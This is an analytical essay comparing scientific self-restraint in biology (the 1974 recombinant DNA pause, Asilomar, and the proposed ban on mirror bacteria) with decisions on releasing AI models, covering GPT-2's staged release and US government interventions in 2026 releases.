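The SPICE balloon stayed on the ground partly because a funder withheld the money, but biologists have sometimes stopped their own work. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause held until a conference agreed on safety rules the next year. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards building mirror bacteria, went further and urged that nobody build them. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life.

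### The 1974 pause and the Asilomar conference

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford showed that separate DNA molecules could be joined. Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, then showed that bacteria would copy the combined DNA as they multiplied. Biologists could now give a bacterium genes from an unrelated organism. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might infect people.

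In 1974 Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to "voluntarily defer" some of these experiments until a conference could discuss them. There had been no accident, and Berg later recalled that no data showed or ruled out a risk to health. Sundaram reports that, as far as anyone can tell, everyone complied, even though Berg and his colleagues had acknowledged in the letter that this might mean abandoning some worthwhile research.

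The conference met for three days in 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Participants agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their containment to the estimated risk of each experiment. Moving a gene between two harmless bacteria might need little more than good laboratory habits. Work with genes from an animal virus might need a specially built room and a host bacterium too weak to survive outside it. Participants also recommended putting off the most dangerous experiments, including those with DNA from pathogens.

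The US National Institutes of Health based its 1976 guidelines on these recommendations. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the Asilomar statement also influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories around the world still use.

### Was Asilomar a success?

Supporters of Asilomar have a good case. Before anyone was hurt, the scientists raised the problem themselves and gave up experiments they wanted to do. They also produced rules specific enough for governments to adopt. The pause was short enough to do little damage to the field, and by 1982 patients could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

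No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic since then, but this is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the experiments may have been harmless anyway.

Critics object mainly to who took part and what they discussed. Sundaram counts about 150 molecular biologists, a handful of non-practising lawyers, one bioethicist and a few journalists under an effective embargo. The scientists may have hoped that self-regulation would prevent stricter outside regulation. They also left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. The historian Charles Weiner argued that they had treated recombinant DNA as "a technical problem to be solved by technical means", which left out the purposes of the research and its possible abuse.

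The first omission was serious because, in the same decade, the Soviet Union was building up a secret biological weapons programme that went on to use genetic engineering. Containment rules protect people only from laboratories whose scientists want to prevent harm, though a meeting of molecular biologists could hardly have stopped the Soviet programme.

The public had more say in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, 2025) describes how the city passed strict ordinances on gene splicing after residents became alarmed. At a hearing, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told professors from both universities to speak in plain English. A community review board then concluded that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not decide the risks and benefits.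 The state's highest court upheld the city's power to regulate the research.

Gillum and colleagues say that the biotechnology company Biogen chose Cambridge for its pilot plant because the rules were clear and consistent. They conclude that regulation helped the local industry. This is hard to prove because companies had other reasons to settle near Harvard and MIT, but the ordinances did not stop Cambridge from becoming a world centre of biotechnology.

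Asilomar is therefore a better model for deciding how to do research safely than for deciding whether to do it at all. Later pauses have mostly been about how to do it safely. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) gives the example of a 60-day moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves in 2012, after two groups found evidence that a more transmissible bird flu virus could be made. New government rules on such work followed. The proposal on mirror bacteria is different because its authors think no level of containment would be enough.

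### Why mirror bacteria might be dangerous

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, a property called chirality. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Chemists can already make many of the opposite forms. These mirror molecules are promising as drugs because the body's enzymes are shaped to fit the natural forms and cannot easily break down their mirror images.

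In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that a mirror bacterium could not evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all of these molecules at once. Nobody has made one, and scientists cannot yet build even an ordinary bacterium from its component molecules.

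Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because the defences of other organisms would not affect them. Early enthusiasts had thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts how the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis suggested that it could be a self-contained system that would not affect other life.

Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain how a person's immune system might fail to respond to mirror bacteria. The immune system first detects bacteria when its sensors attach to molecules on them, and nearly all these sensors fit only the normal forms of those molecules, not their mirror images. Without that first detection, the body might never start making enough antibodies. Antibodies could probably attach to mirror bacteria, but making them usually also requires immune cells to cut up the bacteria's proteins and display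 the pieces. The enzymes that cut the proteins would struggle with mirror versions.

Cooper and Sweere cite two disorders in which people are born without one of these defences. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria might get past more defences than either disorder removes. The comparison is imperfect, though, because some defences do not depend on handedness. Immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres without recognising them, and the reactive chemicals they use to attack what they swallow would also damage mirror bacteria. Nobody knows whether these remaining defences could make up for the ones that failed.

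Outside the body, viruses and single-celled grazers kill large numbers of bacteria. The viruses could not reproduce in a mirror bacterium, and the grazers would have trouble digesting one. But a mirror bacterium would also have trouble feeding, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. It would probably still grow slowly on nutrients that have no handedness.

Mirror bacteria could spread even if they grew slowly. Suppose that mirror bacteria in a pond increase by 10% a day through division and lose 2% a day to heat, drying and other causes. The population grows by 8% a day, doubles about every nine days, and is a thousand times larger after three months. If the losses are 12% a day instead, it dies out. These figures are invented, but they show why the dispute depends so much on whether mirror bacteria could find enough food, as well as on whether anything could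 eat them.

### How the researchers changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, mirror bacteria were a leading candidate by the end of the meeting. That year the foundation awarded nearly $4 million to the University of California, San Diego, and Yale for work towards "synthetic mirror cells".

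Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the enthusiasts for mirror life. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she recalls focusing on one part of the problem and lacking the training to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or human health. Zimmer (2024) reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on threats to humanity. Adamala joined the early discussions, could not think of a reliable safeguard, and began to argue against the work she had been doing.

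She considers this proof that scientists can regulate themselves, but also says they were lucky, which seems more important. The ethicists at the 2019 meeting had not prevented mirror bacteria from becoming a favourite. Around 2020, two synthetic biologists, a philosopher, a social ethicist and a bioethicist also began meeting about four times a year to discuss the ethics of mirror molecules. They later wrote that they had not specifically considered whether anyone should make mirror bacteria. Ethicists were involved early, as scholars of responsible innovation recommend, but only someone looking for catastrophes raised this question.

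The 38 authors published their article in *Science* on 12 December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They included two Nobel laureates and, as Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes, recipients of the 2019 funding. Their main claims were:

- Mirror bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, because immune systems might not recognise them.
- They could spread through ecosystems as an invasive species, and nobody could then remove them.
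- Drugs and other countermeasures might protect some people but could not protect the natural world.
- Built-in safeguards would not make the work acceptable, since accidents happen and someone else could build the bacteria without the safeguards.

The scientists concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that they wanted a ban on research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and asked funders not to support it. They did not object to research on mirror molecules.

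They gave no probability of catastrophe. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said there was not enough information for "a definitive estimate of what the risk would be", according to IFLScience. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* records that experts at a British government meeting in January 2025 noted that many of the risks would remain unclear unless mirror life came into being. Direct evidence therefore seems hard to get, because an experiment that settled the matter could itself cause the catastrophe.

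David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger, although he found the technical report more reasoned. According to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), he wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond, the complex traits that let bacteria cause disease, and the many drugs available. Cooper and Sweere answer the last two points. A mirror bacterium would lack the specialized traits that ordinary pathogens use to invade tissue, but it might do harm simply by multiplying unchecked. Some existing antibiotics should work on it, but antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection. How the immune system might respond remains an open question. Neither Cooper nor Sweere is neutral, since Cooper was one of the 38 authors and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues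 Fund, a nonprofit set up to support discussion of these risks.

### From Paris to Washington

The 2024 analysis had called for a broad debate, and several meetings followed in 2025. In February, scientists and others marked fifty years since the first Asilomar conference with a summit that led to 27 published "entreaties", one of them against creating mirror life. In June, the Institut Pasteur hosted a conference in Paris, where scientists and ethicists concluded that mirror organisms posed significant risks and offered limited benefits, and that nobody should create them. A September workshop in Manchester discussed which steps towards mirror life to forbid, and organisers planned another event in Singapore. Germany's biosafety commission independently reviewed the analysis and supported its key findings.

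UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also raised the risks of mirror life in a 2025 report. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, recommends setting international guardrails well before anyone could create mirror life.

John Glass, a synthetic biologist, said in 2025 that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea (Ireland, 2026, *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*). People agree much less about what to do. In October 2025 Arizona State University, where Guston had developed anticipatory governance, co-hosted a workshop for more than 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists, policy analysts and congressional staff. In live polls, 36% said they did not know how risky it would be to create mirror life, 34% said it would be very or extremely risky, and nobody chose "not risky at all". When asked about prohibiting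 research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, 27% were in favor, 31% opposed a ban and 42% were unsure, but 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation.

Gillum and colleagues, who wrote about the workshop, nevertheless report a consensus that efforts to create mirror organisms should not go ahead. Someone can oppose both the work and a formal ban, but the poll suggests the consensus was weaker than their summary implies.

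The US National Academies had held their own workshop a few days earlier, with 26 presentations over two days. Their *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records individual opinions, not agreed conclusions. One speaker said mirror molecules offered considerable benefits and few risks. Others said that much of the evidence needed to assess the threat from mirror cells was missing, and that experts disagreed widely about how the immune system would respond. One participant thought it was too early to choose how to reduce the risk.

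The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund requested the National Academies workshop and helped pay for the one at Arizona State. Eleven of the *Science* authors sit on the fund's advisory committee. The fund does not seem to have excluded sceptics, who were able to make their case at both events. But given these ties, the number of meetings is poor evidence of independent agreement, and the German review is probably better evidence.

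### Mirror molecules and the disputed line

Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, defended the field in a September 2025 *Nature* essay, which Stephen Turner's *Mirror Life* (2025) summarises. Zhu argued that a mirror organism was far beyond present science, but that mirror molecules could soon be useful as longer-lasting drugs, for storing data, and perhaps for breaking down plastic. Zhu compared a ban now to banning alternating current before electrification, or molecular cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin.

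The insulin comparison weakens Zhu's argument, because biologists paused some cloning experiments in 1974, resumed them under strict rules, and still developed recombinant insulin. Both comparisons also involve technologies whose accidents people could survive and learn from. Turner adds that worst-case fears about biotechnology have repeatedly proved wrong. This argument has the same weakness as the inductive argument against AI risk that Brundage described in 2014.

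Zhu has a better argument about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build a cell's proteins, and a mirror ribosome would build mirror proteins, which Zhu thinks would greatly speed up drug discovery. But a mirror cell would also need a mirror ribosome, so some scientists consider building one a red line. The *Science* paper said its proposed ban would have little effect on useful research, but it did not say which of the steps leading to a mirror cell the ban should cover.

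Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), the five scholars who had been meeting since about 2020, tried to fill this gap. They agree that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but they worry that without a clear line some people will take the ban to permit everything short of a living cell, and others to forbid much of biochemistry. They picture a slippery slope with barriers across it. Researchers would stop at each barrier, and scientists and the public would decide whether to keep it or move it further down.

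A good barrier must be easy to recognise and morally meaningful. Evans and colleagues think "serious disease" is a poor limit for human gene editing because nobody can say exactly where seriousness begins. They prefer the line between changes that affect only the patient and changes that descendants inherit. They say this line has held for 50 years, but that is too generous, because the Chinese scientist He Jiankui crossed it. In 2018 he announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He went to prison and few scientists defended him, so the norm survived.

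They suggest five possible barriers for mirror life, without settling on one. The reservation about the last comes from Cooper and Sweere.

| Step that researchers would not take | Reason to stop there | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Building an ordinary ribosome from scratch | It comes well before any mirror cell | Medicine and basic biology would lose useful research |
| Building a mirror ribosome | Crossing the line would be unmistakable | Researchers would lose a faster way to make mirror drugs |
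| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or wall | Without an enclosure there is no cell | Stopping the next steps could be difficult by then |
| Making a mirror cell that can reproduce | The danger comes from unchecked growth | Scientists would have little reason to go this far and stop |
| Making mirror bacteria that can live outside a laboratory | They could not spread in nature | Someone could remove the safeguard |

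Evans and colleagues say that the mirror ribosome could serve as the forbidden step for now. Gillum and colleagues describe a similar idea from the Arizona State workshop, "evidence gates", which would trigger a review when research reaches a scientific milestone. Both resemble the stage gate in the SPICE project, but they would apply to a whole field, with no single funder to enforce them.

A RAND scientist replied that Evans and colleagues had thought too little about people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people could not do the basic research themselves, but they might be able to make a mirror cell if legitimate scientists had already done most of the work. The scientist therefore wanted a wide "firebreak" between permitted research and a mirror cell, even if that meant giving up some useful science. This is a strong objection to the lower barriers in the table. It is a weaker objection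 to a barrier at the mirror ribosome, if that is still far enough from a living cell.

One of the main open questions at the National Academies workshop was whether a mirror ribosome is far enough from a mirror cell to be safe to build. The biochemist Andrew Ellington thought the ribosome might be a red line because it might open a route to self-replication. Other participants expected major technical obstacles to remain. If many do, researchers could build the ribosome and stop at a later step, but if there are few, the line should come before the ribosome. Progress on ordinary synthetic cells, which nobody has yet built either, should give some indication of how many obstacles remain.

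The answer also depends on how much a mirror ribosome would add. WHO thinks better chemical methods could supply enough mirror molecules for medicine. If so, medicine would lose little from a ban on the ribosome. Zhu's argument needs evidence that important drugs would come much later, or never, without the ribosome.

Research could also show that the danger is smaller than the *Science* paper suggests. Scientists can study how immune systems respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. They can also test how well ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients. By symmetry, mirror bacteria would face the same difficulty with ordinary nutrients, so the results are evidence of how well they would grow. Cooper and Sweere recommend indirect tests of this kind. A strong immune response to a few molecules would be encouraging, but it would not show that the body could defeat a living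 mirror bacterium, so worrying results would probably be easier to interpret than reassuring ones.

People cannot decide from evidence alone how much medical benefit is worth giving up for a given reduction in risk. Evans and colleagues want wider society to help make that judgement, because scientists and bioethicists often assume they know what the public values. The Arizona State participants also called for public engagement, although most of them were professionals.

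### Why restraint is easier here

Scientists lose very little by giving up mirror bacteria, because their main proposed use is making mirror molecules, which chemists can already make in other ways. Recombinant DNA was harder to give up, since by 1975 it already worked and biologists in many laboratories wanted to use it. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave countries a strategic advantage and already existed when diplomats began trying to control them.

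Few people would have to agree not to create mirror bacteria. Mirror biology is a tiny part of synthetic biology, and in October 2025 Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to create the bacteria. No company sells them, and no army has them. The researchers gave up trying to make something that did not yet exist, whereas an AI company that withholds a model has already built it.

There is also time, since most estimates put mirror bacteria at least ten years away. *Mirror life* (2025), a presentation on planetary protection, gives a range of 10 to 30 years. Creating them would also be expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that doing so within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Cuéllar and colleagues think $500 million to $1 billion might speed up the work, possibly with help from AI. The gap between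 these figures shows how rough they are, but a funder's refusal would matter a great deal at either cost.

These advantages could shrink. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes recent symposia in Japan where researchers discussed how to synthesise mirror life, its risks, and estimates of its economic impact. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) say in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Anyone who rejects the warnings, or believes that mirror bacteria could be a controllable weapon, might still try to build one.

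Kalra and colleagues, writing for RAND, think that adaptive governance offers little protection because there may be few reliable warning signs, and containment may become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. The two fields divided in 2014 over this same problem with adapting after the fact. A barrier chosen in advance avoids part of the problem, but only for researchers who announce what they are doing.

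Their strategy starts with China and other scientific powers, because a pact among American allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. They recommend open scientific collaboration and shared risk assessments, with work on laws and treaties at the same time because these take years. They also recommend that the United States promise not to develop mirror life, even if it suspects another country of doing so. An unconditional promise would be a large concession for most weapons but a small one here, because a mirror bacterium released by one country could devastate that country as well, and building a second one would protect nobody.

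Scientists have so far done most of this work without governments. Some signatories of the 2025 appeal wrote in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint was not enough and had to become lasting policy. Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* that, as of July 2026, governments had not yet set out policies on mirror life.

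## Deciding whether to release a powerful AI model

AI companies usually have a finished model and must choose who may use it, whereas biologists gave up mirror bacteria before anyone had made them. OpenAI took nine months to release its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and in June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic. Miles Brundage, whom Beckstead consulted about responsible innovation in 2014, worked on the GPT-2 release. His doctoral dissertation explains why the decision to publish is especially important in AI.

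### AI as a general-purpose technology

In the conference paper *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation*, Brundage (2013) argued that writing on AI's social effects usually dealt with one application at a time. A study of robots in care homes, for instance, is little help to someone developing a general machine learning method. Brundage wanted AI researchers, as part of their ordinary work, to think about the social consequences of design choices, reflect on which problems they chose to work on, and ask the public what it wanted from AI.

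Brundage (2019), in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation he wrote under Guston, added a fourth. Developers should also work out how to prevent harmful uses, and how to cooperate so that they all publish and deploy their systems responsibly. He had come to think his earlier questions took too little account of AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, has uses across most of the economy. A program that recognises images, for example, can already help to read medical scans, sort holiday photographs or track people through a city. AI does fit one common criterion for a general-purpose technology poorly, because the field relies on several quite different methods rather than a single core technique.

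A developer cannot list all the uses of a general model in advance. The reviewers of the SPICE balloon could ask what the hose was for, but that question has no single answer for a program that writes poems, computer code and fake news equally well. Copies of the program also cost almost nothing and spread quickly. When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, a free website had it running in less than an hour. The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which one organisation controls every use of the model. But withholding a model achieves little if another company publishes a similar one, so developers also have to cooperate.

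This argument was stronger in 2019 than it is today. Publishing a model then usually meant releasing its weights, the numbers it had learned in training, so anyone could run it. Many companies now keep the weights and let customers use the model over the internet, so they can watch for misuse and withdraw access. Brundage also never claimed that publication was the only point of control. He noted that a few organisations held most of the skilled staff and computing power, and governments can try to influence those organisations too.

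### Brundage's verdict on AI governance

Brundage found the governance of AI weak on all four dimensions of responsible innovation. On anticipation, he found plenty of forecasts but no common way to compare them, like the one the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change provides for climate. Experts had also missed important developments. A 2005 collection of essays on the next 25 years of AI made only passing mention of neural networks, which later came to dominate the field. On reflexivity, he cited a survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely about the pace of progress but tended to believe their colleagues agreed with them.

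Inclusion had mostly come to mean recruiting more women and minorities into AI research. Brundage thought this was necessary but too narrow. He had attended two of the White House's public workshops on AI in 2016 and found them mostly lectures followed by questions. NASA had done better with asteroids by bringing together representative groups of citizens to discuss options the agency was actually choosing between.

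He thought responsiveness had been minimal. Most statements of principle were too abstract to guide daily work, and people ignored some of the specific ones. In 2011, EPSRC published principles under which robots should not deceive vulnerable users and should be recognisable as machines. Hanson Robotics nevertheless presented its robot Sophia as though it had interests of its own, and Saudi Arabia gave it honorary citizenship.

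This assessment is one scholar's reading of the literature, most of it finished by 2018. Brundage also acknowledged it was unclear whether researchers had changed how they worked, so the low mark for responsiveness partly reflects a lack of evidence.

### A workshop, a survey and two models

Brundage concentrated on anticipation and reflexivity, and tried three methods of improving them. The first was scenario planning, in which a group describes several plausible futures and considers what each would require. In June 2017 he and Lauren Keeler brought 11 people together in Oxford. They combined two uncertainties to produce four futures: whether countries and companies would compete or cooperate over AI, and whether governments would treat it as a security matter. One of these futures had cooperation and little tendency to treat AI as a security matter.

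The participants ran out of time to turn their notes into full stories. Their average confidence in their expectations hardly changed, from 58.75 to 58.59 out of 100. The exercise was useful mainly because it distinguished treating AI as a security matter from not cooperating, two ideas that people had been conflating. Countries can do the first and still cooperate, as they do in arms control. Brundage then checked two influential policy papers from 2016 and 2017 and found that neither considered that governments might come to treat AI mainly as a security matter.

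The second method was expert elicitation, which means collecting specialists' judgements by a set procedure. In February 2017 Brundage and Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, held a workshop on malicious uses of AI with about three dozen experts in fields such as cybersecurity and counterterrorism. The participants rated possible countermeasures for usefulness and feasibility. They agreed almost unanimously on some and disagreed sharply about others. When the organisers circulated a draft report, they learned that proposals that might limit open publication were the most controversial in the AI community.

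The experts foresaw that people would use AI to make fake media. Before the report appeared in February 2018, internet users had begun putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. Others later used the technique for "revenge porn", which the workshop had not considered. This supports Brundage's claim that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose technology, but it also shows that experts can identify broad types of misuse early enough to prepare for them.

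A survey from the Oxford scenario workshop found a similar division over openness. Eight of the nine respondents described AI research as mostly open, and the ninth thought it completely open. When asked how open it should be in future, four said mostly closed, three said mostly or completely open, and two wanted an even mixture. Nine people cannot represent the field, but their answers suggest that experts who agree about the facts may still disagree about what to do.

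The third method was formal modelling. Brundage and the software engineer David Kristoffersson wrote a simulation of AI developers who shared their research to different degrees. To build it, they had to decide what happens when a developer with 10 units of capability and one with 20 share everything they know. If their capabilities are added together, both might reach 30, but if the weaker one catches up to the stronger, both end at 20. Brundage knew of no earlier work that settled this. Different rules for sharing produced different results, many of them implausible, and the simulation never led to a conclusion.

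Brundage had more success with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He asked whether competition over AI might be a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, rather than the arms race people often describe, which nobody can safely leave.

Suppose two companies can each test a new model thoroughly or rush it out. If both test, each gains 4. If both rush, each gains 2. If only one rushes, it gains 3 and the company that tests gets nothing. Both do best when both test, so a company has no reason to rush unless it fears its rival will. With these invented numbers, testing is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. If the gain from rushing alone were 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing is the better choice whatever the rival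 does.

In a stag hunt, companies that can show each other they are testing have enough reason to keep doing so. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, somebody has to change the rewards, for example by enforcing minimum safety standards. Brundage did not establish which game AI companies or countries are playing, and the answer could change as the profits from being first grow.

### GPT-2 in four steps

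OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text to predict the next word, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs. On 14 February 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*, the company said it would withhold the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of what OpenAI feared: fake news, emails that impersonated real people, and automated abuse on social media.

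OpenAI had made GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger versions generally wrote better, so the company released the smallest first. This staged release gave its researchers time to study each version before publishing a larger one, and gave other people time to prepare.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
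| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, to help others detect it |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. They also made agreements with four outside research groups. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how easily software could recognise the model's writing.

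The results were mixed. Middlebury's researchers trained versions of GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and found that the models could produce consistent propaganda. In the Cornell study, readers gave the three larger models credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The second-largest model was already public, and OpenAI took the small gap between its score and the largest model's as a reason to publish the largest.

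This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but if a company uses it repeatedly, each new model might be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the total increase could be large without any one release looking alarming. Someone therefore also has to compare each model with a fixed standard.

OpenAI's detection program recognised text from the largest model about 95% of the time, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. For example, if 1% of a million posts on a website were machine-written and the program classified 95% of each kind correctly, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people. More than four in five of the flagged posts would therefore be written by people.

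Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but little sign that anyone was doing it. Those people seemed to lack the skill to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, so warning about the danger may have drawn attention to it. They acknowledged that they could not observe skilled groups such as intelligence agencies, and knew that several governments had experimented with language models. Their monitoring is therefore reasonable evidence about amateurs but weak evidence about states.

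### Was the caution justified?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that the reaction from academic specialists in language processing had been largely negative. Many said the model was nothing special and accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF thought the debate was important but objected to hinting at dangers without evidence. The complaint was fair in February, though later reports partly answered it. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

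Others objected that withholding GPT-2 was pointless because students could copy it. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, built a version and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs in August, partly to show that the model could be copied. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought such copies had made OpenAI's caution moot, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil society group, called the staged release "a useful experiment".

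These cases support Brundage's point about cooperation, since one conversation stopped Leahy and nothing stopped the Brown students. Brundage also recognised that staged release suits only some models. GPT-2 differed from earlier programs mainly in its size, so at first only organisations with a lot of computing power could match it. A new method that runs on an ordinary computer would be much harder to hold back. Staged release also requires the developer to keep the weights secure. Stability AI, for instance, offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

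OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and no wave of misuse occurred during that time. The delay may have helped, or the model may never have been very dangerous; it is unclear which from the available evidence. It is also unclear whether the pause in recombinant DNA research before the Asilomar conference prevented any harm. Waiting nine months was a small sacrifice for the chance to check GPT-2's risks, although the delay would have been harder to accept if the model had been saving lives.

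How OpenAI made the decision is a more serious problem. Its staff consulted AI researchers, activists and companies that disinformation campaigns might target, but OpenAI chose its partners and made the final decision itself. In August OpenAI said a partner's findings, or misuse of the third model, might still change its plan. Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that weighing harms against benefits had been difficult and that developers urgently needed a principled way to do it. The SPICE team, by contrast, had to satisfy five set criteria, and the research councils could refuse the money.

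Brundage helped write the February announcement and was second author of the report on social impacts. His dissertation then used GPT-2 to illustrate its argument. He disclosed his involvement, but his account is still that of a participant, not a neutral observer.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. If the company chose, outside testers might worry about losing access for publishing unflattering results. The board would make their findings more trustworthy, but it could not stop a release unless somebody also gave it that power.

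### Government intervention in 2026

Anthropic made a similar decision about a much more capable model, Mythos. According to The Blaze, Mythos was very good at computer hacking, and the company at first kept it from the public as too dangerous, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. The danger was easier to test than GPT-2's. Researchers can test whether a model can break into a piece of software, but it is hard to measure how large amounts of persuasive text would affect public debate. But the company that built the model again decided who could use it.

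The US government soon took a larger part in such decisions. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models before release. According to Lawfare, the White House had cancelled an earlier signing ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders, including the president's former AI adviser David Sacks. Some feared that the order would slow American companies in their race with China, and others that a voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing. The version Trump signed twelve days later cut the early access period from 90 days to 30.

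By then Anthropic had released Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) describes as the public version of Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center calls this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

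On 26 June, OpenAI also restricted the release of a model, at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company, under pressure from the administration, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted.

Two think tanks concluded that the voluntary review had become a licensing system in practice. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it involuntary licensing, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress called it "voluntary" in name only. They are probably right, because a company that has seen the government force a rival to withdraw its best models has a strong reason to agree to a request.

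The government's evidence is much harder to assess than OpenAI's was in 2019. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the action against Fable 5 to security fears. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic. The two had been feuding since the company tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of its models. Both motives may have played a part. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes the interventions as made case by case without clear rules, so outsiders had no standard to check them against.

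The Center for American Progress notes that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an exact description of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. But that doesn't justify withholding who makes the decision, what kinds of danger count, or how a company can appeal.

Few people seem to have had a say, and nobody appears to have held anything like the public workshops on SPICE. Technology leaders influenced the executive order. Lawfare reports that the order gave the review to the security establishment instead of the civilian standards office that had previously run the government's tests. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticizes the order's reliance on broad executive discretion.

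There is still a good case for letting a government stop a release. A company that profits from a model has an interest in finding it safe, much as the physicists who reviewed the colliders wanted the experiments to go ahead. Anthropic itself argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though Transformer called the actual system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". In 2019, OpenAI published a good deal of evidence but was accountable to nobody. The government could stop a release in 2026 but published little evidence. Responsiveness requires both published evidence and an authority that can stop a release, because people can't correct a bad decision that affects them without knowing the reasons for it.

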